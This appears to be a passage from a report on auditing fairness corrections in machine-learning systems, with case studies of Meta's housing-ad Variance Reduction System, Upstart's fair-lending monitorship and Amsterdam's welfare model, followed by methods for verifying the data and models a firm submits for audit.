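In Narla's consumer lending example, a model initially predicted default 2.8 times as often for borrowers in the lowest income quarter as for those in the highest. After the fix, the ratio was 0.97, but the share of borrowers predicted to default had risen from under 4% to about 40% in every income group, twice the real default rate of 20%. The fairness rule may not have caused all of this increase, because the software also changed how it balanced missed defaults against false alarms.

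To catch levelling down, an auditor should check each group's own results as well as the gap between groups. Tan and colleagues use a no-harm test, which requires that no group do worse than under a carefully tuned ordinary model. In their test on celebrity photographs, one training penalty raised a score for equal selection rates from 67 to 93 out of 100. But it failed the no-harm test because accuracy for the worse-served sex fell from 83.8% to 77.1%. The ordinary model must be well tuned because almost any fix would look harmless next to a poorly tuned one. They also found that a well-tuned ordinary model often matched the specialised methods.

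Levelling down seems less common with tables of records, such as loan applications, than with images. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the disadvantaged group's selection rate rose significantly in 164 of 256 cases and fell in 8, while the favoured group's fell in 133. The methods mostly moved favourable decisions from the favoured group to the disadvantaged one.

Chen and colleagues also applied one method only to the disadvantaged group and left everyone else's predictions unchanged. The disadvantaged group kept its gains and the other group lost nothing. But compared with applying the method to everyone, the remaining gap was often larger, and the overall selection rate rose by 3.3 points instead of 2.3. A lender may be able to make the extra loans, but an employer with ten vacancies can't hire more than ten people. The approach also treats people differently because of their group, which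 may be illegal.

### Whether the law allows the correction

All four methods use the protected characteristic somewhere. The legal risk depends largely on where.

Group-specific thresholds carry the most legal risk, because applicants with the same score can get different decisions based on their race or sex. For employment tests, the US Civil Rights Act of 1991 expressly forbids different cut-off scores by race or sex. Lenders have similar worries. Black and Stoyanovich's *Responsibility in the Data Science Lifecycle* reprints a 2023 paper by Black and five colleagues, which describes how outside investigators looked for a fairer version of the lender Upstart's model. The investigators ruled out methods that used race to change the model's behaviour, and warned that some would create "independent fair lending risks". The CFPB's new focus on intentional discrimination gives US lenders another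 reason for caution.

Supporters of group-aware correction argue that a model can disadvantage group B through proxies, so a lender that can't use group membership to correct this may have to leave the bias in place. McConvey and colleagues write that Canadian human rights frameworks focus mainly on discriminatory outcomes and so allow the use of demographic data to promote equity.

Both sides can draw on the US Supreme Court's decision in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven had discarded the results of a promotion test because white firefighters did better than minority candidates, and the court ruled against the city. But it said that before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it to be fair to people of every race. Reweighting and training constraints look more like designing a test than discarding its results, since the finished model can apply one rule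 to everyone without knowing their group. An opponent could reply that giving a record more weight because of the applicant's race is still a decision based on race.

Black and her co-authors favour a more cautious approach. A firm can train many models that don't use race or sex, measure the gap between groups for each, and choose a less discriminatory alternative that predicts about as well. It then uses race or sex only to compare finished models, which the researchers think avoids the legal scrutiny that other methods attract. However, the best of these models may still have a large gap.

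In the EU, Article 4a of the AI Act may let a firm process data on ethnicity to correct bias, but the firm may still not be allowed to treat ethnic groups differently. An auditor should record exactly where a fix uses the protected characteristic and get legal advice before recommending the fix.

### What the auditor has to know

Recomputing weights or thresholds takes no more mathematics than comparing a dataset with a census. For these two methods, the arithmetic is not what makes a mathematical fix harder to audit than a data fix. The auditor needs knowledge that counting records doesn't require:

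| Knowledge | What it lets the auditor judge |
|---|---|
| How base rates affect each fairness measure | Whether the firm chose a suitable measure or merely a flattering one |
| How to read a training formula | Whether the code penalises the gap that the firm reports |
| How models memorise training data | Whether the firm tuned the fix on suitable records |
| How results vary between runs | Whether a small gap is typical or lucky |
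| How to tune an ordinary model | Whether the comparison makes the fix look better than it is |
| Discrimination law | Whether the firm may use the fix at all |

General training in machine learning may not be enough. The paper in Black and Stoyanovich's reader also describes an exercise with 37 students on a graduate course who had all taken a machine learning class. After a 45-minute lecture on how bias enters a system, they had half an hour to diagnose a harmful model and suggest remedies. Many struggled to identify the sources of harm or choose a suitable fix. A professional auditor should do better with more time and a real system to inspect, but auditors still need practice in diagnosing bias as well as in building models.

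The auditor may also have to program the method. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) reviews methods that aim for fairness both between groups and between similar individuals, and finds public code for only 56% of them. If a firm uses one of the others and won't share its code, the auditor has to rebuild the method from a written description. If the auditor's results then differ from the firm's, the auditor can't be sure which of them made a mistake.

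## Three mathematical fixes examined by outsiders

Outsiders have examined mathematical fixes at the social media company Meta, the lending platform Upstart and the city of Amsterdam. Meta's official reviewer received only totals from the company. Upstart's monitor worked with real loan data and trained its own versions of the model. In Amsterdam, journalists obtained several versions of a welfare model and data on the people it had scored.

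### How Meta adjusts its housing ads

An advertiser on Facebook or Instagram chooses a target audience, but Meta's software decides which members of that audience see the ad. In June 2022, the US Justice Department sued Meta over housing ads. It alleged that the software used information related to race and sex to predict who would find an ad relevant, so the people who saw a housing ad differed from the audience the advertiser had chosen. Meta denied wrongdoing and settled immediately. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) required Meta to pay a penalty of $115,054 and build a Variance Reduction System (VRS) to make the two audiences more similar in sex and estimated race.

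VRS works by changing bids. Each time Meta can show someone an ad, it holds an auction among the advertisers who want to reach that person. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula by which the ads compete:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the chance that the person will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. Suppose the bid is 10, the quality score is 0.10, and Meta's software estimates a 3% chance that a particular woman will click. The ad's total value is 10 × 0.03 + 0.10 = 0.40, so it loses to a rival ad with a total value of 0.45. If the ad has been reaching too few women, VRS can multiply the bid by 1.2. This raises the total value to 12 × 0.03 + 0.10 = 0.46, and the ad wins.

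A machine learning model decides whether to raise or lower each bid. It receives a numerical summary of the person and the latest measurement of who has seen the ad, but not the person's sex or race. The summary must carry some information about group membership, or the model couldn't steer the ad towards the group that was seeing it too little. Meta doesn't tell advertisers how VRS changed their bids or costs.

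### Meta's ratios and targets

Meta counts an impression each time it shows an ad. The eligible ratio is a group's share of the impressions that the target audience received from all ads in the past 30 days. The delivery ratio is the group's share of the impressions for one particular ad.

Suppose that women in an ad's target audience saw 60,000 ads last month and men saw 40,000. The eligible ratio is 60% women and 40% men, even if the audience contains equal numbers of each, because people who use Facebook more count for more. Meta then shows the housing ad 2,000 times, 900 of them to women, so the delivery ratio is 45% women and 55% men. The settlement uses "variance" to mean the total variation distance between the two sets of shares, which is 15% here. To match the eligible ratio, Meta would have had to show the ad to women instead of men 300 times.

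The targets set a minimum for coverage, the share of housing ads whose variance stays below a limit. The U.S. Department of Justice (2023) listed targets in a letter to the court that rose in three stages that year. The table gives the targets for the first and last stages for ads with more than 1,000 impressions, and the coverage Meta reported for the first stage.

| Limit on variance | Target for April 2023 | Coverage reported for that period | Target for December 2023 onwards |
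|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, at most 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% |
| Sex, at most 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race, at most 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race, at most 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% |

The final targets for all ads with at least 300 impressions are slightly lower, at 90.2% for sex and 80.1% for estimated race with a 10% limit. Meta takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames and postcodes, so the targets for race depend on the accuracy of those estimates.

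### What Meta's reviewer checked

The settlement required an independent reviewer with expertise in algorithmic fairness who had not worked for either side on the matter. Meta proposed the consultancy Guidehouse and paid its fees, and the Justice Department agreed to the choice.

Every four months, Meta sent Guidehouse a file on housing ads with at least 300 impressions. For each ad, the file gave a coded reference number, the impression totals used in both ratios for each group, and the variance Meta had calculated. Guidehouse applied the formula to these totals and counted the ads below each limit. In its first report, its results for ads with more than 1,000 impressions matched Meta's, with a difference of 0.0% in every row of the table above. Guidehouse also verified that Meta had met its targets for May to August 2024.

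These checks confirm that Meta did its calculations correctly, but they are much weaker evidence that the inputs were right. Imana and colleagues point out that Guidehouse ran no test ads and had no privileged access to Meta's internal data. If Meta's file recorded 900 impressions for women when the true number was 700, reapplying the formula would not reveal the mistake. Meta also estimated the eligible ratio from a sample, with a target size of 6,000 users, and added random noise to protect privacy.

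Guidehouse had the right to ask for anything else it needed, but only to verify the targets, and a court could settle any dispute about a request. Guidehouse received no information on costs and had no duty to find out whether more people were seeing housing ads.

### What the targets left out

Imana and colleagues found three ways in which Meta could meet the targets without giving more people access to housing ads.

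First, the targets count impressions instead of people. Suppose the eligible ratio is 50% for each sex. If Meta shows an ad for a home once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman, the variance is zero, even though only one woman has seen it. Measuring reach, the number of different people who see an ad, would prevent this.

Second, an ad with 1,000 impressions counts as much towards coverage as an ad with a million. The 81% target for race lets Meta exceed the 10% limit on 19% of ads, and Meta could choose the largest ones. To see how much this might matter, the researchers took a sample of nearly 33,000 US political ads from 2024, which had received 1.3 billion impressions. The largest 19% of the ads accounted for 78.9% of those impressions. The researchers assumed that housing ads vary in size in a similar way. They had no evidence that Meta was favouring small ads, but Guidehouse already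 had the impression counts and could have checked by comparing the sizes of the ads that met the limit with those that didn't.

Third, the targets allow levelling down. Meta could reduce the variance by showing an ad to fewer men without showing it to any more women. Imana and colleagues recommend requiring that the fix not reduce an ad's total impressions.

*Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) adds that the system doesn't address discrimination based on disability or national origin, or against combinations of groups such as Black women. Ebadolahi wrote the guide for the advocacy group Upturn with feedback from two of the researchers, so its other criticisms largely repeat theirs.

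### Testing the system with paired ads

Imana and colleagues also tested VRS from the outside, using only the tools available to any advertiser. They ran the same ad twice, once with VRS and once without. Meta applies VRS to any ad that the advertiser labels as a housing ad, so they turned it on by adding the label. They advertised things other than housing, because Meta may reject a housing ad that lacks the label.

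The researchers chose six ads:

- a hair product, which they expected Meta to show mostly to Black women
- golf, which they expected Meta to show mostly to white men
- two universities, whose ads had shown bias in earlier research
- an insurance product and a financial product

The researchers built audiences of 30,000 people from North Carolina's voter records, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and received about 1,500 impressions on average. Because Meta doesn't report the race of the people who see an ad, the researchers arranged the audiences so that they could infer race from location. They ran the two copies of each ad on separate audiences so that the copies wouldn't bid against each other. Testing six ads for both race and sex, with three repetitions, produced 36 pairs.

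| | Without VRS | With VRS |
|---|---|---|
| Variance by race below 10% | 0 of 18 ads | 18 of 18 ads |
| Variance by race below 5% | 0 of 18 ads | 15 of 18 ads |
| Average number of people reached | Baseline | 9.82% lower |
| Average cost of reaching 1,000 people | Baseline | 12.02% higher |

The system made little difference to variance by sex, which was already below 5% without it in 15 of 18 cases.

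The researchers couldn't see Meta's eligible ratios, so they used the average delivery ratio of their own VRS ads as the baseline. This weakens the variance figures because it assumes that VRS had the right target and makes ads with VRS look closer to it. But VRS clearly changed who saw the hair product ad, regardless of the baseline. Without VRS, between 60% and 65% of the ad's impressions went to Black users, compared with 43% to 44% in all three repetitions with VRS.

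VRS didn't necessarily help the group that had been missing out. For the hair product, the researchers compared the reach of both copies of the ad within each group, three times by race and three times by sex. In four of the six comparisons, the ad reached fewer people in both groups when VRS was on. This is levelling down in practice, though the evidence comes from a single ad.

Imana and colleagues also found a problem that Guidehouse's reports could not have revealed, because the settlement covers only housing. Meta's head of civil rights announced in October 2023 that the company had extended VRS to US employment and credit ads (Austin, 2023, *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*). When the researchers labelled the hair product ad as an employment or credit ad, 55% to 60% of its impressions went to Black users, much closer to the result with no fix. Meta has no legal duty to meet the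 housing targets for these ads, and without published targets for them, it is unclear what the extension commits Meta to do.

### A cheaper fix for the same problem

Imana and colleagues tried a much simpler method to test whether fairness had to raise costs. Instead of one $20 campaign with VRS, they ran four $5 campaigns, one each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. They compared the two approaches 36 times.

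Splitting the budget reached more Black, white, female and male users in nearly every comparison, and it cost less per person. An outsider can also understand it immediately, while even an advertiser can't see how VRS changed a bid.

Splitting a budget equally between groups doesn't guarantee equal impressions, because some groups cost more to reach, and the number of campaigns grows quickly as an advertiser adds characteristics. Advertisers also couldn't do this for real housing ads, since Meta forbids them to target by sex and the settlement rules out targeting options that describe protected groups. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could split budgets for advertisers, using the race estimates it already makes for VRS. A court might object more readily to separate budgets for each race than to VRS, which acts through a model that never receives anyone's race. Still, the experiment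 shows that a fix with lower costs was possible, which matters in deciding whether Meta had a less discriminatory alternative.

The tests could not show why VRS raised costs, because Meta keeps the bid adjustments secret. They covered only six small ads in one state, so the averages may not apply to a national campaign by a large property company.

### When court oversight was due to end

*Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, a January 2023 press release from the U.S. Department of Justice, described the settlement as the first time a court would oversee Meta's ad targeting and delivery. The targets, the reviewer's reports and the court's jurisdiction applied only until 27 June 2026, and the settlement didn't require Meta to keep VRS running afterwards. The Justice Department and Meta could have jointly asked the court to change the agreement.

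The public record doesn't show whether Meta has since kept the system, weakened it or switched it off. Meta promised in December 2023 to post the reviewer's future reports on the page with Austin's announcement, but added no more updates there. The U.S. Department of Justice's page on the case, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, lists five reports up to December 2024 and has not been updated since January 2025. An outsider could look for an answer by running the paired ads again, since that test never depended on the settlement.

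### Upstart and its monitor

Upstart uses machine learning to assess and price loans on behalf of banks and investors. Its model considers information that most lenders don't use, such as where an applicant went to college. In February 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center, a campaign group, concluded that Upstart charged more to people who had attended colleges serving mostly Black or Hispanic students than to otherwise similar applicants. Upstart disputed this. That December, Upstart, the campaign group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, agreed to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. Relman Colfax worked with two other firms, Sentrana and BLDS.

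Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the monitor's final report, describes a fix that Upstart made before the testing began. The company began grouping colleges by their graduates' income instead of their students' average admissions test scores. It also adjusted the incomes for minority-serving colleges, which it defined as those where at least 80% of students belong to the same racial group.

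For example, suppose graduates earn an average of $40,000 at minority-serving colleges and $50,000 at others. A minority-serving college whose graduates earn $44,000 is 10% above the average for its type. Upstart would treat it like a college of the other type whose graduates earn $55,000, which is also 10% above average. An auditor with a list of colleges and incomes could check this adjustment in a spreadsheet. It is harder to say whether 80% is the right cutoff, since a college where 75% of students are Black would get no adjustment.

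The monitor had much better access than Guidehouse. Upstart provided data on applicants and borrowers, details of the model and the software that turns its predictions into prices. The monitor could therefore train alternative models and see how they would have treated real applicants. Safeguards for confidential information made the work slower than an internal test would have been. The public reports leave out many results, including the exact impact ratios, so readers have to trust the monitor on those.

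### Testing for proxies

The monitor first looked for proxies for protected characteristics. US law generally forbids a lender from using a close proxy in a credit model, just as it forbids using race itself. The monitor defined a close proxy as a variable whose predictive power comes only or mainly from its correlation with a protected characteristic.

This definition separates whether a variable can reveal someone's group from whether that is why the variable is useful. Some of Upstart's variables were good at predicting whether a borrower was 62 or older, but the monitor found no evidence that this explained most of their value in the model. For instance, older people tend to have longer credit histories, and a long history can be informative at any age. The monitor also found no strong sign that any single variable was a proxy for race, national origin or sex.

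After seeing the results, Upstart put its existing policy on age in writing, and later strengthened it. The policy caps variables that measure time. For example, a lender might treat every credit account older than 120 months as 120 months old, so that the model can't use the difference between a 15-year-old account and a 40-year-old one to pick out older applicants.

The monitor's test covered one variable at a time, so it could not detect whether a machine learning model had combined several harmless variables into something that closely tracks race. The monitor therefore couldn't rule out proxies, even with access to the data.

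### Searching for a fairer model

The monitor next compared approval rates. It looked for a fairer model if a gap was statistically significant and the impact ratio was below 0.90, a stricter threshold than the four-fifths rule's 0.80. Black applicants' ratio was below 0.90. Women were also approved less often than men, but their ratio was above 0.90.

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022), the third report, explains how the search for a less discriminatory alternative worked:

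1. Try many combinations of Upstart's existing variables, leaving some out each time.
2. Adjust the settings that control how the model learns.
3. Train each version and measure both its accuracy and the gaps between groups.
4. Reject any version that is meaningfully less accurate, creates a new disparity for another group or significantly worsens an existing one.

None of this used race as an input to the model. The monitor used estimates of applicants' race only to compare the results.

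Upstart measures accuracy with an error score that combines predictions of whether borrowers will default and whether they will repay early, which costs investors interest. A lower score is better. The monitor focused on two alternatives, Model 2 and Model 4.

| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error score | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Impact ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher still, at 0.90 or above |
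| Applicants accepting a loan | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Investors' expected profit | About 3.6% lower | About 12.2% lower |
| Monitor's view | Probably viable | Not recommended |

The profit figures assume Upstart's own model predicts every loan correctly, which the monitor knew to be false. They also can't include profits from people the model would wrongly refuse. Upstart would earn more in fees under either alternative, because more people would take loans, but its investors might leave if their returns fell.

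Upstart had updated its model before the monitor finished its analysis, so the monitor asked the company to apply the same method to future versions rather than adopt Model 2. Upstart accepted nearly everything, including the 0.90 threshold, but rejected the monitor's test of whether an alternative was accurate enough.

### The dispute over accuracy

The disagreement began with how Upstart tests a model. It divides its loan data into equal parts, trains the model on all but one, and measures the error on the part left out. It repeats this until it has left out each part once. The error varies from part to part because some sets of borrowers are harder to predict.

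The monitor used this variation to calculate an "uncertainty interval" for Upstart's existing model. With five parts, the average score had a standard error of 10 points, so there was about a 68% chance that a repeat of the test would give an average within 10 points of the original. The monitor would treat an alternative model as good enough if its average fell within that range. Upstart wanted to compare the two models directly on the same parts of the data and measure the uncertainty in the difference between them.

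An invented example shows how the two methods can give opposite answers:

| Part left out | Existing model's error | Alternative's error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 980 | 984 | 4 |
| 2 | 1,010 | 1,016 | 6 |
| 3 | 995 | 1,000 | 5 |
| 4 | 1,025 | 1,029 | 4 |
| 5 | 990 | 996 | 6 |
| Average | 1,000 | 1,005 | 5 |
| Standard error | 7.9 | | 0.4 |

The monitor's method gives the existing model a range of about 992 to 1,008, and the alternative passes because its average of 1,005 is within that range. Under Upstart's method, however, the alternative is worse on every part, and the average difference of 5 points is more than ten times its standard error, so the alternative is almost certainly less accurate.

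Upstart's method is better at establishing whether one model is less accurate than the other. Cases that are hard to predict raise both models' errors, and comparing the models directly cancels this out. Testing two models on the same applicants gave an auditor a more precise check of a data fix for the same reason. Upstart also argued that it differs from a bank because its business depends on offering investors the most accurate predictions it can.

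The monitor replied that a real difference can still be too small to matter. When Upstart launches a model, it accepts that the error may turn out several points higher than the average, so it is hard to argue that an alternative likely to perform within the same range fails to meet its needs. Upstart had also tuned its own model for the error score, so nearly any alternative would score slightly worse. A lender that rejects every alternative with a measurably worse score will rarely adopt one, which makes the search for alternatives "window-dressing".

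The monitor had some evidence that small differences in performance shrink in practice. It trained two models on loans made before December 2018, one of them with smaller disparities for Black borrowers. The fairer model was 8.9 points worse on other loans from the same period but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019, and it did better on two of the five parts of the later data. The test used a simpler model than Upstart's. The later loans were also not a completely fair test, because the monitor had used later data to choose which variables to remove. Separately, Model 2 was as good as Upstart's model at predicting default alone.

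Still, the uncertainty interval is an awkward measure of what matters to a business, because its width depends partly on how the lender runs the test. The monitor calculated that using 15 results instead of five would shrink the interval from 10 points to about 5, though an alternative would affect investors just as much. Noisier data would widen the interval, so a lender with less reliable tests would have to accept larger losses of accuracy.

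Some lenders avoid this problem by setting a limit in advance. The monitor gives the example of a lender that rebuilds an ageing model only after a standard measure of accuracy has fallen by more than 5%. That lender could hardly reject a fairer model because it lowered accuracy by 5%. This kind of limit is based on what the firm already does, and an auditor can check it without advanced statistics.

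The law didn't settle the matter. The standard in the official commentary on Regulation B was whether a lender's need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by a less harmful practice, and the monitor acknowledged that a court might side with Upstart. The CFPB has since removed the effects test from that regulation, so a federal court is less likely to answer the question for personal loans.

### The method nobody outside Upstart checked

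During the monitorship, Upstart developed its own method for finding fairer models, based on adversarial debiasing. It told the monitor that the method was efficient and effective at reducing disparities, and presented a summary of its findings. The monitor did not validate the method, because of the impasse and because the monitorship was nearing its end.

Upstart also planned to use the new method less often than the monitor wanted. Because of the cost, Upstart would apply it to disparities with an impact ratio below 0.80. Between 0.80 and 0.90, it would keep using a more traditional search unless the model was also overestimating a group's risk of default. The monitor recommended using the new method whenever the ratio was below 0.90, provided the method worked.

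The monitor had three years, real data and a team of specialists, but its reports don't show whether Upstart's main mathematical fairness method makes lending fairer.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to help decide which welfare applications its staff should investigate. The model used 15 pieces of information about each applicant and left out sex, age and nationality. The city trained it on the results of past investigations. In June 2025, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published an investigation of how the city had tried to make the model fair.

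The city's tests showed that the first version wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch citizens. Its team reweighted the training records to correct this, and the model then looked much more balanced on past cases. In 2023, the city piloted the reweighted model on new applications. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch citizens more often than others, and women more often than men. It was also no better than the city's caseworkers at picking out applications that needed investigation. The city ended the project that November.

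The city had tested the model for bias against the groups it was worried about. The reporters tested different groups and found that the model also wrongly flagged applicants with children more often, a bias the city's documents hadn't mentioned.

An auditor who confirmed every weight in the training file could still have expected the wrong result, because the weights corrected a pattern in past cases that differed from the pattern among new applicants. The training data also covered only people whom staff had already decided to investigate, so it couldn't show how often everyone else made mistakes. Amsterdam found the problem because it measured the pilot's results before relying on the model, and it was willing to stop.

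### The expertise each audit used

| Audit | Expertise it used | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Guidehouse's review of Meta | Applying one formula to a table of totals | Meta's coverage figures followed from its own data |
| Imana and colleagues' test of Meta | Designing experiments, buying ads and inferring race from location | VRS changed who saw ads, but raised costs and reduced reach |
| Relman Colfax's monitorship of Upstart | Fair lending law, statistics and machine learning | A fairer model was available, at a disputed cost in accuracy |
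| Amsterdam's pilot and the reporters' investigation | Data science to build and reweight the model, then comparisons of error rates by group | The fix did not carry over to new applicants |

The settlement required a reviewer with expertise in algorithmic fairness, but Guidehouse's calculation needed little more than a spreadsheet. There was little use for that expertise with the data Meta provided. A more skilled reviewer with the same file could have checked whether large ads were exceeding the limits, but not whether the file was accurate.

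Imana and colleagues learned more about Meta's fix without seeing any of its code. The 72 ads in their main experiment had a combined budget of only $1,440. The scarce resource was knowing how to keep other causes from affecting the comparison, a skill that social scientists and medical researchers share with computer scientists.

The Upstart monitor needed the widest range of skills, because it had to use machine learning to train alternative models and legal knowledge to decide which ones a lender must adopt. Its experts could measure the loss of accuracy to a tenth of a point, but they and Upstart disagreed about how much accuracy a lender should have to give up for a smaller disparity. A regulator could set that limit without training a model itself.

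## Confirming that the data and model shown are the ones in use

Process audits and outcome audits both assume that the auditor sees the lender's real records and the model that decides real applications. The lender can choose what it shows, so the auditor has to confirm separately that both are genuine. Most safeguards need only care and ordinary computing. Cryptography is useful when the records or the model have to stay secret.

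### Drawing the sample

The easiest safeguard is for the auditor to choose the records. The lender hands over a complete numbered list of applications. The auditor generates random numbers only after receiving the list, then asks for the matching files.

In *ZK-SR117*, Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026) propose a formal version for US bank examiners. The bank freezes its full set of records on a specified date. The examiner then publishes a random number, and an agreed formula turns it into a list of rows to sample. The number comes from a public source of randomness on a timetable published in advance, so the examiner can't influence the sample either. Their experiments used a fixed string instead of the random number, so the full procedure is still only a design.

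A random sample can contain too few people from a small group. In one study, an early sample of 64 mortgage applications included only 12 from nonwhite applicants, and its approval gap was far from the true one. Later samples had a preset number of people from each group, chosen at random within the group.

### Comparing records with an outside source

An auditor who samples only from the lender's file can't find records that are missing from it. The auditor therefore also needs a source that the lender doesn't control, such as a credit bureau's log of the lender's credit checks. The auditor should compare a sample of the lender's records, say 100, with this source to test whether they are accurate, then look for 100 of the source's entries in the lender's file to test whether the file is complete.

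If 5% of applications were missing from the file, the auditor would have a 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, chance of finding all 100 outside entries in it. If only 1% were missing, the chance would be 37%, and the auditor would need about 300 entries to bring it below 5%.

Guidehouse had no outside source to check the totals that Meta supplied. Mortgage lenders are easier to check because they already file loan records with US regulators. Uddin and colleagues suggest that a bank lock the records to be sampled on the day it files, which would tie the audit to a dated official document. They haven't implemented this part either.

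### Fixing versions with fingerprints

A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short string that a standard formula computes from a file. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one digit gives a different one. At the start of the audit, the lender gives the auditor fingerprints of its training file and its model. Anyone who later receives a copy of either can recompute its fingerprint in seconds and see whether it matches.

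This exactness is also a drawback. Shen and colleagues point out that trivial changes to a text alter its fingerprint even when the meaning stays the same. If the lender saves its file with the columns in a different order, the new fingerprint won't match, so the auditor and the lender should agree on a format first. A match is also not evidence that the data are accurate.

A tree of fingerprints lets an auditor check one record without receiving the others. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a version in which software computes a fingerprint of each record together with its label and source. The software then computes a new fingerprint from each pair of fingerprints, and repeats this until one remains. For a file of 10,000 records, 14 fingerprints are enough to show that a record belongs to it.

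*Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a training log that a firm can add to but not edit. Outsiders could use it to check whether a given record was in the training data, which would help an auditor confirm that the model was not trained on the test applicants.

### Replaying decisions

To connect the fingerprinted model to real decisions, the lender needs to log each applicant's inputs, the model's fingerprint, the score, the decision and any change by staff. The auditor picks 300 decisions at random, runs their inputs through the model again and compares the results with the log. If all 300 match, the auditor can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the logged decisions would change if rerun. The rerun has to use the same numerical format and random seed as the original. The auditor should also compare some log entries with the letters that applicants received.

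*FairProof* (2024) describes a cryptographic alternative that lets customers verify that the same hidden model makes every prediction. It also gives them a certificate of how fair the model is for people like them. The method was practical only for tiny models. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports that FairProof took several minutes for a neural network with 130 parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

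### Repeating the audit after an update

A new fingerprint means the model has changed. The auditor can then run the previous test applicants through both versions, and add new applicants in case the mix has shifted. Upstart updated its model before its monitor had finished, so a regulator may have to do this often. The amount of work depends on how many queries (requests for the model's decision) each audit needs.

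Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, compare three approaches:

| Approach | What the auditor does | What raises the number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| Direct estimation | Queries random people from each group and compares approval rates | More groups, or a more precise answer |
| Reconstruction | Builds a copy of the model and measures the copy | A more complex type of model, or a more precise answer |
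| Bias probes | Submits one person from each group and learns only how their decisions differ | More complex differences between groups, or a more precise answer |

Direct estimation needs no more queries for a huge neural network than for a one-line rule. If approval rates are near 50%, querying the model on about 770 people from each group is enough to measure the gap between the groups' rates to within 5 percentage points.

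Reconstruction can take far more queries, and it gives the auditor a working copy of the firm's model. Bias probes reveal less. If the model approves the person from A and refuses the person from B, the auditor sees only a difference of 1. Bias probes save queries by skipping pairs whose answer follows from earlier ones, but the auditor must start with a set of possible patterns that includes the true one. In tests on three datasets, bias probes were generally more accurate than the other methods after 1,000 queries, although reconstruction was almost exactly right when it identified the model. For a lender that will answer a few thousand queries, direct estimation is usually good enough and takes only arithmetic.

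### Auditing a model that will change

An auditor could try to extend an audit result to a later model by requiring that model to produce the same outputs as the audited one on every audited case. After a reconstruction audit, however, there may be so many cases that the firm could hardly change the model.

In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) ask the firm to declare the family of models it might switch to. The auditor then uses a sample of the current model's decisions to work out which models in that family would keep the same gap in approval rates between groups. The number of decisions the auditor needs depends on how many different patterns of unequal treatment the family can produce, which Ajarra and Basu measure with the SP dimension.

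Take two people from group A and one from group B. A model can approve or refuse them in eight ways, but these produce only five different gaps:

| Approved from A | Approved from B | Ways to do this | Gap (A minus B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 | 50 points |
| 1 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 2 | −50 points |
| 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 1 | 100 points |
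| 0 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 1 | −100 points |

Auditing the gap is never more complex than learning every decision, because the auditor has fewer possibilities to tell apart. The reduction in complexity may be modest, since the formulas for the two tasks are otherwise much alike. If the list of possible models is finite, growing it from 100 to a million only about doubles the number of decisions the auditor needs.

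If the family of models has unlimited complexity, no finite sample is enough, so a regulator can't approve every possible future model in advance. It can approve updates within a declared family or require a new audit for each update. An approved update preserves only the gap in approval rates, so the auditor would still have to check the new model's error rates.

### Proving a group's share without showing the records

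Sometimes an auditor has no legal right to see the training records, or privacy rules keep the firm from sharing them. The firm may still be able to prove that 20% of them come from group B. Duddu, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning*, call this property attestation. One of their methods uses two servers run by independent companies:

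1. The firm writes 1 for each record from group B and 0 for every other record.
2. It splits each number into two random-looking pieces and sends one piece to each server.
3. Each server adds up its own pieces.
4. The servers combine their totals to get the number of B records.

The example below uses three records and keeps only the last two digits of every sum:

| Record | Value | Server 1's piece | Server 2's piece |
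|---|---|---|---|
| From group B | 1 | 37 | 64 |
| From group A | 0 | 82 | 18 |
| From group B | 1 | 55 | 46 |
| Total | 2 | 74 | 28 |

The two totals add up to 102, which leaves 02, so two of the records come from group B. Neither server can tell which ones, because each piece is random on its own. The servers can also jointly compare the count with the required share, so that the auditor learns only whether the file passes. All this works only if the two companies follow the procedure and don't pool their pieces.

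The auditor also needs proof that the firm trained its model on those records. In the method of Duddu and colleagues, the servers train the model themselves, using only the pieces, and the auditor checks that the result behaves like the firm's model. Checking the group share required only about 0.01 gigabytes of communication, but training even small models this way took between 18 and 35 minutes and required up to 1,438 gigabytes of communication.

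They also tried to infer the group share from the finished model's parameters, which takes much less computation. On census data, this worked perfectly when the training file had no women or only women. When women made up about half the records, the test accepted only 13% of the models that should have passed, with its threshold set to wrongly accept 5% of the others. The researchers therefore suggest using it as a first screen and letting firms that fail request the check that takes more computation.

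Secure hardware is another option. *Laminator* (2024) uses it to sign a statement that links a dataset's fingerprint to its group ratios. Uddin and colleagues note that such hardware runs at nearly normal speed, but the auditor has to trust its manufacturer, and researchers have found security flaws in some of these products.

### Proving that a secret model is fair

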